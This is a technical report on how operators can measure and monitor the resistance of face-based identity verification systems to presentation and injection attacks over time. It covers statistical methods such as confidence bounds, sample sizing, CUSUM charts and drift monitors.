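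Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a system is secure when testers have spent more time trying. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days trying to inject images into a product from the vendor iProov without finding a method that worked. The product rejected 1.3% of genuine users in that testing, so it did not stop the attacks by rejecting nearly everyone.

Some penetration tests do find problems. Incode, another vendor, hired SocialProof Security, which made more than 110 attempts using 13 types of attack. According to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*, no attack got past the mobile app, but injection attacks repeatedly succeeded against the web version until Incode fixed the problem. A bank that tested only the app would have missed this. The test also averaged only eight or nine attempts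 per attack type, which is enough to find an obvious weakness but not to estimate a success rate.

A public bounty offers money to anyone who can beat the system. The vendor FaceTec has run one since autumn 2019, now worth $600,000 in total across five levels of attack. Participants use accounts that FaceTec provides and must beat the latest version with a method the company has not patched. They must submit video proof and a full description. In FaceTec (2025), a summary of its own testing, the company reports that nobody has claimed a bounty in more than five years.

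It is hard to know how much the lack of bounty claims proves, because no one counts failed attempts. The product could be strong, or few people may have tried seriously, and a criminal with a working method might earn more by using it than by claiming the bounty. The bounty also covers the latest version in FaceTec's environment, while a bank may run an older version with its own threshold. FaceTec also uses laboratory tests, but the summary lists no PAD test between February 2019, on version 6.9.11, and June 2023, on version 9. A customer who wanted to know about the versions in between would have had to test them.

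The hypothetical bank could reasonably test with stored samples after every update, run a full live round at longer intervals, submit a few unannounced applications in between, and use a penetration test to check for injection. It doesn't need its own bounty program if the vendor runs one.

### Tuning, conflicts of interest and fraud alarms

Vendors may tune their products to a repeat test. A vendor that sees the same fixed set every year has an even better chance to prepare than one that gets FIDO's recipes before a certification test. The harm is limited, because a product trained to stop the four fixed species does protect customers against those four. But the result is misleading if the operator takes it as a measure of resistance in general. The refreshed set guards against this as long as the vendor doesn't know it in advance. A product that stops every fixed attack but does badly on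 simple variations of them has probably been tuned.

Test images are harder to keep secret on a live service than in a laboratory, because the vendor's servers may receive every one. FIDO bans giving vendors the test images. An operator has to write that ban into its own contract, and should replace the refreshed set after each round in case the ban fails. ANSSI requires providers to keep the test plan and results confidential.

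Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Innovatrics chose its own tester, Citadelo, after a customer demanded independent proof, and the hackers' account of the test appeared with a quotation from the vendor's product manager. The findings could still be correct, but a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle, and a vendor can decline to publish a bad result.

ANSSI lets the provider test its own service despite the conflict of interest, but the provider's own specialists in document fraud and biometric fraud must approve the report, and the provider must treat error rates worse than those it declared as an incident. For outside evaluations, ANSSI (2022) requires the evaluation centres to have the skills for such tests, which it checks by auditing their means, resources and experience.

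An operator can choose and pay the tester itself, agree on the fee before the result is known, and ask for the full log as well as the summary. Changing testers now and then also helps, but it makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones. According to Biometric Update, ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, say that test specifications are not widely available or harmonised across Europe, so two laboratories may well get different results from the same system. When the operator changes laboratories, the old and new ones should each test the same version once.

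The last, practical objection is that the test may trigger the bank's fraud controls. Hundreds of failed selfies from the same few faces and phones look like fraud, so the bank may lock the accounts, block the phones or put the volunteers' names on a list that other banks can see. Exempting the test accounts from all controls would avoid this, but the test would no longer measure the service that attackers face.

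The bank can test in two rounds. In the main round, it lifts the limit on repeated tries, as FIDO recommends for certification, and stops any report about the volunteers from leaving the bank. PAD, the matcher and the reviewers work as usual. In the second, much smaller round, all the controls stay on, and the testers record how many tries they get before something stops them.

The two results should be read together. In the example, the fabric mask got through 4% of the time. If each try were independent, an attacker with FIDO's maximum of five tries would have a 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, chance of succeeding. But tries with the same mask are rarely independent. If all nine successes came from one volunteer's mask, the risk to that person would be much higher than 18%, and the other 14 masks would never have got through in the test. The log of artefact numbers shows how the successes were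 spread across the masks.

### After a failed round

The bank should define failure before the round, for example as a rate above a preset limit for any species or a clear rise in the rate for the fixed set. Under ANSSI's definition, the provider has an incident if the measured rates are worse than those in its published policy, and it must inform the agency without delay.

The testers then confirm the result by repeating the successful attack with the same artefact, with a new one of the same species and with a different tester, and by checking the log for a setting that someone forgot to restore. This should take days at most. If the attack is cheap and works often, the bank should start limiting the damage before the check is finished.

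Restricting the service can be disruptive. After the Chaos Computer Club's test in 2022, gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, barred health insurers from using video identification. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to a blanket ban without notice and argued that gematik should have worked with the providers under suspicion to find solutions. It also complained that patients now had to go to an insurer's office or a post office in person. Bitkom had an obvious interest in defending the providers, but its complaint about patients is fair. An operator can avoid some of this disruption by deciding in advance what it will do if the system fails a round of testing.

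A narrower restriction is often enough. Suppose the invented bank opens 2,000 accounts a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing every application would take 100 hours a day, or about 14 people. If the attack works on only one phone model and a fifth of applicants use it, reviewing their applications would take 20 hours a day, or about three people. The bank can also ask these applicants to have their passport chip read or to visit a branch. Human review is worth adding only if reviewers caught this attack in the test round.

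The repair depends on whether an update made the system worse or the weakness was always there. Either way, the testers should run both sets again after the repair. The fixed set shows whether retraining has made the system worse at detecting older attacks. The refreshed set should include variations of the attack that succeeded, made from new photos and materials, because a vendor can train the system to recognise only the particular artefacts used in the earlier test. The restrictions should stay until both results are in.

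The bank also has to tell those who rely on the system about the weakness. Its fraud team needs to know which past accounts to recheck. The vendor's other customers may have the same weakness, so the contract should require the vendor to warn them. The bank's own customers need to know whether they are at risk and what they can do about it. Among phone makers, Speight found that Xiaomi warned owners about photo attacks on 26 vulnerable models tested between 2023 and 2025, while Motorola and OnePlus had released 27 vulnerable models since October 2022 without what Which? considered an adequate warning. A useful warning names the affected versions and a safer alternative, such as a PIN, but does not explain how the testers got in.

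## Telling a real change from chance between test rounds

A test in which no attack succeeds does not show that the success rate is zero. For example, Biometric Update reported no errors in BixeLab's Level 3 test of Oz Forensics, but the test consisted of only 100 attacks across four species.

### What a result of zero can rule out

Let p be the true share of attacks that succeed, and assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

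(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 100 attacks in a test round fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance.

The published result does not give the number of attacks per species. If they were split evenly, each species would have had 25, and the bound for a single species would be 11.3%. The pooled bound of about 3% applies only to the average across species, so the test can't rule out a system that lets through 11% of one kind of mask and none of the other three.

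The masks also imitated only five people. If a mask either always works or never does, testing it again adds no information, and each species provides just five independent results. The bound would then be 45%. The right bound is presumably between 11% and 45%.

A common shortcut, the "Rule of 3", approximates the 95% bound as 3/n. The FIDO Alliance also uses an 80% bound, about 1.61/n. It requires the upper bound for false accepts and false rejects to be below its limit, but for attacks it compares only the measured rate with the limit. A product that accepts 10 of 150 attacks from one species therefore passes FIDO's 7% limit with a measured rate of 6.7%, although the 95% upper bound is about 11%. Some products that pass probably have a true rate above the limit.

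Several tests of Oz Forensics recorded no successful attacks, but they differ in which true success rates they can rule out. Audette (2021), in *Oz Forensics PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter*, reported no successes in iBeta's 1,500 attacks, which used five species on two phones. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics refreshes biometric PAD compliance with high accuracy in BixeLab test* reported the same for more than 600 attacks with 12 species in 2025. The table also includes BixeLab's 2023 test of BRYK.ID and assumes an even split where the source gives only a total.

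| Test with no successful attacks | Attacks per species | 95% upper bound per species |
|---|---|---|
| Oz Forensics, Level 3 | 25 | 11.3% |
| Oz Forensics, Levels 1 and 2, 2025 | About 50 | 5.8% |
| BRYK.ID, 2023 | 150 | 2.0% |
| Oz Forensics, Level 2, 2021, both phones | 300 | 1.0% |

The three Oz tests used different software versions and different attacks, so the zeros in their results are weak evidence of whether the product's resistance has changed.

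### How many attacks it takes to see a rise

If BixeLab repeated the Level 3 test with the same 25 attacks per species, it could miss a serious decline in the system's resistance. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a rise in successful attacks at least as large as the observed one if the true success rate has not changed. If no attacks succeeded in the first round, 5 of 25 (20%) would have to succeed in the second for that chance to fall below 5%. With 225 attacks per round, 5 successes would also be enough, a rate of only 2.2%.

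A tester can work out the necessary size in advance by choosing the rise to detect, the acceptable risk of a false alarm and the power, which is the chance of noticing the rise if it is real. With p₁ as the old rate, p₂ as the new one and p̄ as their average, the number of attacks per species in each round is:

n = [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. A rise from 1% to 5% then requires:

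n = (0.397 + 0.202)² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 224

| Old rate | New rate | Attacks per species per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,826 |
| 1% | 3% | 605 |
| 1% | 5% | 224 |
| 1% | 10% | 79 |
| 5% | 10% | 343 |

The formula treats the counts as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when the first round is likely to have only two or three successes. A standard correction for Fisher's exact test raises the required number of presentations per round from 224 to about 272. Testing for small rises is impractical for most operators because it can take 1,826 paper-mask presentations in each round.

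In the invented bank's fixed set, photos on a phone screen succeeded in 4 of 225 attacks in one round and 19 of 225 in a later round. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase. The p-value is 0.36 for recorded videos, which went from 3 successes to 5, and 0.5 for prints, which went from 2 to 3.

A high p-value doesn't show that nothing changed, though. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate of prints runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.4. The rate could have tripled without the test detecting it. An operator who wants to claim that a new version is no worse should decide beforehand how large a rise would matter, and check that the whole interval lies below it.

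### Several attempts on the same person

The calculations for two rounds all treat the attacks as independent, but the bank's 225 attacks came from 15 people with 15 attempts each. Some people's photos work better than others, so attempts with the same face tend to give the same result. The usual correction is the design effect, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same person:

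design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 15 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.4, so 225 attacks carry about as much information as 94 independent ones. The bank would need 538 attacks, or 36 people making 15 attempts each, to match 224 independent attacks.

More attempts with the original 15 people would not solve the problem, because the information can never exceed that of 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150 independent attacks. Using more people with fewer attempts each is more efficient. With 5 attempts per person, the design effect is 1.4, and 63 people would provide enough information with 315 attacks. But each new volunteer needs another set of artefacts and another test account, so the cheapest design depends on whether recruiting people or presenting attacks costs more.

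The same is true of honest users. For matchers, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) gives a rule of thumb for the false reject rate (FRR), the share of honest users rejected. With 10 images per person and G people, the 90% confidence interval extends about √(FRR ÷ 10G) either side of the estimate. Testing ten times as many people narrows the interval to about a third of its width. Even with 1,000 people, an estimated rate of 0.01% would have a margin of error as large as the estimate.

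The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The tester can estimate it from the log if there are enough successes, but not if there are none. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) used a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from person to person and produces an interval that is wider on one side than the other.

Resampling is simpler. FIDO describes it for false accepts and false rejects, and it also works for attacks. A program draws 15 volunteers at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, then draws from each one's attempts in the same way and calculates the success rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. With only 15 people, the interval is still rough. If no attack succeeded, every resample will also give zero, so the tester has to use the formula for zero successes instead.

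Adjusting for a design effect of 2.4 raises the p-value for the bank's phone-screen photos to about 0.02. This is probably too high, because both rounds used the same 15 people. If one volunteer's photos are always easy to pass off as genuine, they raise the success rate in both rounds, and the effect largely cancels out in the difference. Resampling volunteers, with each one's results from both rounds kept together, accounts for this.

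### Stored samples and two software versions

When a tester runs saved images through two versions of the software, every image has a pair of results. In this invented example, a bank has 900 saved attack images:

| | New version blocks | New version accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 835 | 25 |
| Old version accepts | 5 | 35 |

The old version accepted 40 attacks and the new one accepts 60. If the tester treats these as two separate samples of 900, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, which is weak evidence. But 870 of the images had the same result both times and say nothing about which version is better. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the 30 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 25 is:

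p = 2 × (sum of C(30, k) for k from 0 to 5) ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 images. The paired test is much stronger because both runs use the same people, artefacts, phones and lighting.

If the software always gives the same answer for the same image, all 30 changes are real, and the tester doesn't need statistics to confirm them. The p-value helps the tester judge whether the new version would also do worse on similar attacks outside the saved set.

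Clustering matters for that question too, because if all 25 newly accepted images show the same two volunteers, the update may have a problem with those two faces rather than a general weakness. The tester can count volunteers instead of images. If the new version did worse on 12 of the 15 volunteers, better on 2 and no differently on 1, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.013.

If the vendor provides scores as well as decisions, the tester should compare the scores too. Attack scores may move towards the threshold without crossing it, which can be an early warning. A new version may use a different scale, so the tester has to compare its attack scores with its scores for genuine users.

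### A running score for small, frequent tests

An operator may prefer to present a few attacks every week rather than wait a year for a full round. Comparing each week with the last would show little, because 20 attacks with a 1% success rate usually produce no successes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which hospitals use to monitor surgery, adds up the evidence over time. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) proposed it for German hospitals, where the annual review could take up to a year and a half to respond to a problem.

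The score C starts at zero, and each attack changes it by a weight W:

new C = max(0, old C + W)

The weight compares how likely the result is at an unacceptable success rate with how likely it is at the normal one. For a normal rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 5%:

W for a successful attack = ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = 1.61

W for a blocked attack = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = −0.041

A successful attack is five times as likely at a 5% success rate as at 1%, so it raises the score a lot. A blocked attack is almost equally likely at both rates, so it lowers the score only slightly. The score can't fall below zero, because a year of blocked attacks would otherwise push it so low that a later rise in the success rate could go unnoticed.

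If the operator sets the alarm level at 3, two successful attacks in a row trigger the alarm by raising the score from 0 to 3.22. They still trigger it with five blocked attacks between them, when the score reaches 3.01, but not with six, when it reaches only 2.97. Three successful attacks trigger the alarm if no more than 44 blocked attacks separate the first from the last.

The choice of level is a trade-off between false alarms and slow detection. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* expresses it through average run lengths, the average number of observations before an alarm. The run should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. For the weights above, and assuming independent attacks, the averages are:

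| True success rate | Alarm level 3 | Alarm level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | About 1,130 attacks | About 3,450 attacks |
| 5% (unacceptable) | About 63 attacks | About 87 attacks |

At 20 attacks a week, level 3 would produce a false alarm about once a year and take about three weeks to detect a rise to 5%. Level 4 would produce a false alarm about every three years and take just over four weeks to detect the same rise. A bank that responds to an alarm by running a full test round may well prefer level 4 despite the extra week.

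Hubig and colleagues argue that practitioners find it hard to choose an average run length because the distribution of run lengths is very skewed. They instead set the alarm level by choosing an acceptable chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. A program simulates many sequences of results at the normal rate, records the highest score in each, and sets the level so that only the chosen share of sequences exceeds it. *CGR-CUSUM* also limits the simulated chance of a false alarm, to 5% over six years, and notes that another group used a level of 3.5, in line with other literature. An operator who presents 1,000 attacks a year and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm per year would need a level well above 4.

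The chart is unreliable when there are very few attacks. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for hospitals with about seven cases a year missed the deterioration. For a rare complication, a single case was enough to raise the alarm, and about 15% of the charts for small hospitals gave a false alarm, far above the target.

The chart also depends on the normal rate, which the operator has to estimate from earlier rounds. If the true rate was 2% all along, a chart built for 1% would raise a false alarm about every 280 attacks at level 3. Presenting one unusually good print several times in a row can also cause a false alarm, because it can produce two quick successes. The operator should spread the attempts with each artefact over different weeks.

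### Many species at once

Each species tested in a round adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 14 species separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance that the system appears to have got worse on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Splitting the results by phone and lighting adds more comparisons. Testing four species on three phones in two kinds of light makes 24 comparisons, which raises the chance to 71%.

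The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For the bank's four fixed species, the threshold would fall to 0.0125, and the phone-screen result, with a p-value of 0.02 after allowing for clustering, would no longer be significant. The correction also increases the number of attacks needed. To detect a rise from 1% to 5% with the same power, the tester needs 345 attacks per species per round with four species and about 453 with fourteen.

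It often takes less work to test at the 5% level first and then repeat the attacks, with fresh attempts, only for the species that fail. A species that hasn't changed has only a 0.25% chance of failing twice, and with 14 unchanged species, the chance that at least one fails twice is about 3.4%. The second test can also miss a real rise, so it should be at least as large as the first.

The species with the highest measured success rate in a round usually has a lower true rate. If 14 species all have a true success rate of 2% and each is used in 150 attacks, at least one of them will have six or more successes, a measured rate of at least 4%, in about 70% of rounds. When the tester tries that species again, its rate will probably fall even if the vendor has done nothing. A vendor could mistake this drop for proof that its fix worked, so the operator should compare repeat tests from before and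 after the fix, leaving out the round that first raised suspicion.

### Changes in the test itself

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it does not show that the software caused the difference. If the testers have become more skilful or the prints are sharper, a large enough number of attacks will also produce a small p-value.

A different mix of phones between rounds can change the overall attack success rate even if the system hasn't changed. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time on one phone and 10% on another, switching from 150 attacks on the first and 75 on the second to 75 on the first and 150 on the second raises the expected rate from 4% to 7%. The tester should compare the rounds separately for each phone and then combine the differences, for example with a Mantel-Haenszel test, which works for any number of phones.

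Testing a saved copy of the old version in the same round avoids most of these problems, especially if the testers present each artefact to both versions on the same day, in random order. In the bank's example, 5 successes in 225 on the old version against 19 on the new one give a one-sided p-value of 0.003 before allowing for clustering. The p-value from comparing the two rounds was slightly lower, at 0.001, but the same-round comparison is much better evidence that the update caused the increase.

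### Attack success over time in malware research

With more than two rounds, the operator can plot attack success against time. Researchers already do this month by month for malware detectors, which classify programs as harmful or harmless. Their methods are useful here, but their results don't apply to face recognition.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors for Android malware on apps from 2021 and updated them every month. They then attacked each month's version from July 2022 to December 2024, adding harmless code to malware to disguise it. Their measure is the share of detected malware that the attacker manages to disguise. To summarise 30 months in one number, they used the area under time (AUT), which *DRMD* (2025) gives for any measure P over N periods:

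AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] ÷ 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

If 2%, 2%, 8% and 3% of attacks on a face system succeed in four equally spaced rounds, the AUT is (2 + 5 + 5.5) ÷ 3, or 4.2%. A system with a steady 4.2% would have the same AUT but would never have let 8% of attacks through. The operator should therefore keep the curve for each species, with its confidence intervals and the dates of updates, and use the AUT only as a summary.

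The AUT is also unreliable when some periods have few attacks. Herzog and colleagues found it too unstable in one experiment because some detectors caught only a handful of malware samples a month, so they divided all successes by all attempts instead. If one of two attacks succeeds in one month and one of 100 in the next, the AUT is 25.5%, while this pooled rate is 2%. Live attacks on face systems are slow, so test rounds will often have few of them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports 379,680 attack evaluations on malware detectors, which would take more than 12,000 hours at the bank's two minutes per attack.

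McFadden and colleagues also found that detectors became easier to fool as they aged. Their attack disguised 70% of malware from the detector's training year, 79% from the following year, and 89% and 95% from the two years after that. Part of the rise could come from the choice of malware, since they attacked only samples that every detector caught before modification, and that group changes from year to year.

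In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues kept the attacker fixed for three years, much like a fixed attack set. Without updates, detectors trained on disguised malware let through about 0.4% of attacks but became poor at finding ordinary new malware. Monthly updates with ordinary samples largely solved that problem, but attack success rose to about 21%. When each update also included freshly disguised samples, attack success stayed below 1%. An operator who looked only at detection of ordinary malware would have considered both kinds of update a success.

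Comparing versions on different attacks can also mislead. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares nine detectors using only malware that all nine catch before it is disguised, because otherwise each would be tested on a different set. The common set had between 54 and 541 samples, depending on the month and threshold. With 54 samples, one successful attack changes the success rate by almost two percentage points, and even if no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is 5.4%.

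For a face system, the corresponding precaution is to check the artefacts' likeness on the fixed reference system, never on the system under test. Otherwise, a stricter new matcher would reject the weaker artefacts before the test began, and the remaining attacks would succeed more often than the full set would.

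## What routine operation can reveal between tests

An operator that runs a full attack test once a year collects records between tests, usually a decision, two scores, a phone model and a software version for every check. These records describe honest users well but contain very little about attackers, because the system logs a successful attack as an accepted customer.

### Nineteen acceptances in a million

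Suppose a service runs a million checks in a month and 100 of them are presentation attacks. If 1% of attacks succeed, one gets through. If an update raises the success rate to 20%, 20 get through, and the month's log has 19 more acceptances and 19 fewer rejections.

Honest users hide that difference. At a BPCER of 2%, the system rejects about 20,000 of them a month, and the number varies by chance. If each check is independent, the standard deviation is:

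√(999,900 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 140

A change of 19 is about a seventh of that. The drop between two months would reach two standard deviations only if rejections fell by about 400, which would take roughly 2,100 attacks a month. Real months also differ in phones and lighting, so the true variation is larger than 140.

Staff are also unlikely to investigate the change, because slightly fewer rejections look like an improvement. Even if they could identify every blocked attack among the 20,000 rejections, they would see the number fall from 99 to 80 and might reasonably conclude that fewer people had attempted attacks.

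Payment companies have a similar problem, because they learn which transactions were fraudulent only when customers complain. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this delay the blind period. In an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, Solozobov introduced artificial changes and withheld the true labels for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without labels caught every change that made the transactions themselves look different. It missed the change that made more transactions fraudulent without altering how they looked. The detection rates apply only to that dataset, but the limit is logical. If a mask and a live face give the software identical input, no statistic computed from that input will reveal the mask.

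### Signals that help

Some records are more useful than the overall rejection rate. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD and matcher scores | Updates, changed settings, a new mix of users | Hours to days | Nearly all scores come from honest users |
| Rejections by phone and software version | A fault or looser setting on one device | Days | Rates for rare phones are noisy |
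| Repeated attempts | Attackers who need several tries | Minutes to days | Misses attackers who succeed at once |
| Samples sent to reviewers | New kinds of artefact | Hours to days | Reviewers see only doubtful cases |
| Confirmed fraud | Attacks that succeeded | Weeks to months | Some victims never notice, and other frauds look similar |
| Reports from other operators | Attacks that may arrive soon | Weeks to months | Spectacular cases get the most publicity |

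**Scores.** A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of scores in each band before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Solozobov reports that practitioners typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift. With just two bands, accepted and rejected, the 19 extra acceptances give a PSI of about 0.00000002. Even a rise in rejections from 2% to 5%, which would turn away 30,000 more honest people a month, gives only 0.03. An operator therefore needs narrower bands and an alarm level based on its own quiet months.

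Scores are most useful for detecting changes made by the operator or vendor, because an unannounced update can shift a million scores on the same day. The shift may be harmless, though. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that changes in the data do not always affect performance, and that measuring errors directly requires true labels.

**Rejections by phone and version.** Attacks are rarely spread evenly over devices. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 injection attacks in web browsers. Attacks made up 9% of all sessions, but 4% of those in Chrome on Android and 74% of those in Firefox on Windows. These shares depend on how the researchers assembled the data, so they are not attack rates for any real service, but they show how far the share for one browser and operating system can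 be from the average.

Splitting the figures by phone model makes a small change easier to see. If all 100 attacks in the example came from a phone model with 10,000 checks a month, the 19 missing rejections would be 1.4 standard deviations instead of a seventh of a standard deviation. That is still weak evidence, because an operator watching 50 equally common models would see a drop that large in about four of them each month by chance.

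**Repeated attempts.** NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* recommends checking how often attempts come from the same source and identifying devices by their hardware and software. Both checks can expose an attacker within minutes. But they become less effective as the system gets weaker, because attackers need fewer attempts. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can keep trying will fail 99 times on average before succeeding, compared with four times at 20%. A fall in repeated failures can therefore mean that the system has become easier to fool.

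The operator also has to choose what to count. In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man accused of using face-swapping software in a certificate provider's video identity checks. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) reports that he made 38 attempts using more than 30 people's identities, so a limit on attempts per identity would hardly have affected him. The investigation began when the company flagged a series of suspicious requests. Police later linked more than 320 phone lines to 24 mobile devices, which suggests that counting attempts per device or phone number would have been more useful.

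**Samples sent to reviewers.** People can notice things that the software was not built to detect. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that in the Spanish case, the swapped face disappeared for about a second and staff saw the man's real face. However, most services send reviewers only the cases that the software marks as uncertain, so reviewers never see an artefact that it accepts with high confidence.

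Reviewing a random sample of accepted selfies would remove this bias, but it takes too much work. With 20 successful attacks among 980,000 acceptances, a sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to check about 136,000 selfies, which would take nearly 380 hours at ten seconds each, and they would still have to recognise the attack. It is more practical to review accepted cases that share a phone, address or payment card with a known fraud.

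**Confirmed fraud** is the only signal in the table that counts successful attacks, and an increase is easy to notice because the normal number is so low. If the operator eventually confirms half of the successful attacks, it would expect 0.5 cases a month at the old success rate and 10 at the new one. At the old rate, the chance of three or more cases in one month would be only 1.4%.

Fraud cases show how many attacks succeeded but not how many were attempted. Twenty successes could come from 100 attacks with a 20% success rate or from 2,000 attacks with a 1% success rate. If the earlier success rate was 1%, the system got worse only in the first case.

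A fraudulent account may also be opened without any PAD error. The Standard's *Supplement store used as front to lure elderly into dummy account scam* describes a Hong Kong group accused of tricking at least 41 people into having their faces captured for what they thought was a shop membership. Police said the suspects used the victims' faces to open virtual bank accounts. If the victims were in front of the camera, accepting them was the correct PAD result. The group had operated for about six months and was discovered only when one victim's family became suspicious.

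An operator may know that an account is fraudulent without knowing which check failed. In *Identity Verification*, Cruz Cain (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee about suspected fraudulent accounts that had passed the checks of Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. The anti-fraud team investigated after an alert and found signs of fraud in all of them, but the testimony does not say whether a face comparison, a document check or something else let them through.

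NIST recommends tracking the failure rate of each step of the identity check, and tracking confirmed, suspected and user-reported fraud separately. It adds that payment fraud data can reveal weak identity checks. An operator can learn of fraud sooner by telling people when someone has passed a check in their name. NIST requires services to send this notice to an address or phone number they have validated, with instructions for disputing the check.

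Reports of attacks on other services can warn an operator before its own is attacked. The OECD's public incident monitor lists the Spanish case as *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), and Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025) describes how Singapore's financial regulator warned banks about incidents elsewhere. Such reports seldom include the figures a tester would want. Spanish police, for example, have not disclosed how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. A report is therefore a reason to try the same class of attack, but it gives no estimate of how well the attack would work on another product.

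An operator that buys identity checks as a service may not receive any of these signals unless its contract provides for them. Biometric Update reported that the US Department of Labor named the lack of real-time visibility into authentications as a major challenge with Login.gov.

### How a drift monitor works

A drift monitor looks for samples that differ from those the detector learned from. It is called unsupervised because it needs no labels for the incoming samples. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, describe a monitor for detectors of fake speech. It works on a finished detector without retraining it:

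1. The detector turns each recording into 1,024 numbers, its internal representation, just before it decides whether the speech is fake.
2. The researchers run the detector's training recordings through it and calculate the average and spread of these numbers, once for genuine speech and once for fakes. These are the two references.
3. For each new recording, the monitor calculates the distance to both references.
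4. It compares each distance with a limit, set so that 95% of the training recordings behind that reference fall within it.
5. A recording near only one reference is familiar. A recording near both is ambiguous, and one near neither is new.
6. The detector's decision stands for familiar recordings. Ambiguous and new ones go to a reviewer.

With z for the numbers of the new recording, μ for the reference average and Σ for the reference spread, the distance is:

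d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the number lies from the average. A value of 6 against an average of 4 is one standard deviation away if the standard deviation is 2, and four away if it is 0.5. Trivial differences can therefore produce huge distances in directions where the training recordings hardly vary. To prevent this, Prokeš and colleagues blended the measured spread with a uniform one. For one detector and dataset, the blending cut the share of recordings sent for review from 49.3% to 23.2%. An operator comparing alert rates between months therefore has to keep such settings fixed.

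An earlier method, from *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025), measures how far a whole batch of fake speech has moved from a reference set. Someone has to find the fakes first, and the result does not identify individual recordings for review.

### What the speech study found

Prokeš and colleagues trained two detector designs, AASIST and MHFA, separately on two speech benchmarks from 2019 and 2024, producing four detectors. They tested each one on both benchmarks and on In-the-Wild, a more realistic collection. The table covers the two detectors trained on the newer benchmark, ASVspoof 5. Its last column gives a calculation of how many fakes would have got through if reviewers had received the same share of recordings at random.

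| Detector and test data | Fakes accepted without monitor | Fakes accepted with monitor | Recordings sent for review | Fakes accepted with random review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 59.43% | 0.15% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 32.28% | 0.02% | 78.0% | 7.1% |
| AASIST, In-the-Wild | 55.01% | 0.02% | 90.7% | 5.1% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 54.08% | 0.85% | 95.1% | 2.6% |
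| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 17.29% | 0.00% | 81.1% | 3.3% |
| MHFA, In-the-Wild | 61.72% | 0.02% | 79.5% | 12.7% |

The monitor cut automatic acceptance of fakes to below 1% in every case. In the first row, it sent almost everything to reviewers, so random selection would have done nearly as well. In most other rows, it chose what to send to reviewers far better than chance. The figures also depend on reviewers catching the fakes, which the study did not test.

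At the hypothetical bank with 2,000 applications a day and three minutes per review, an alert rate of 78% means 78 hours of review a day. The rates were lower for the two detectors trained on the 2019 benchmark when they were tested on that same benchmark. The monitor sent 17.9% and 21.0% of recordings for review, which would still take 18 to 21 hours a day.

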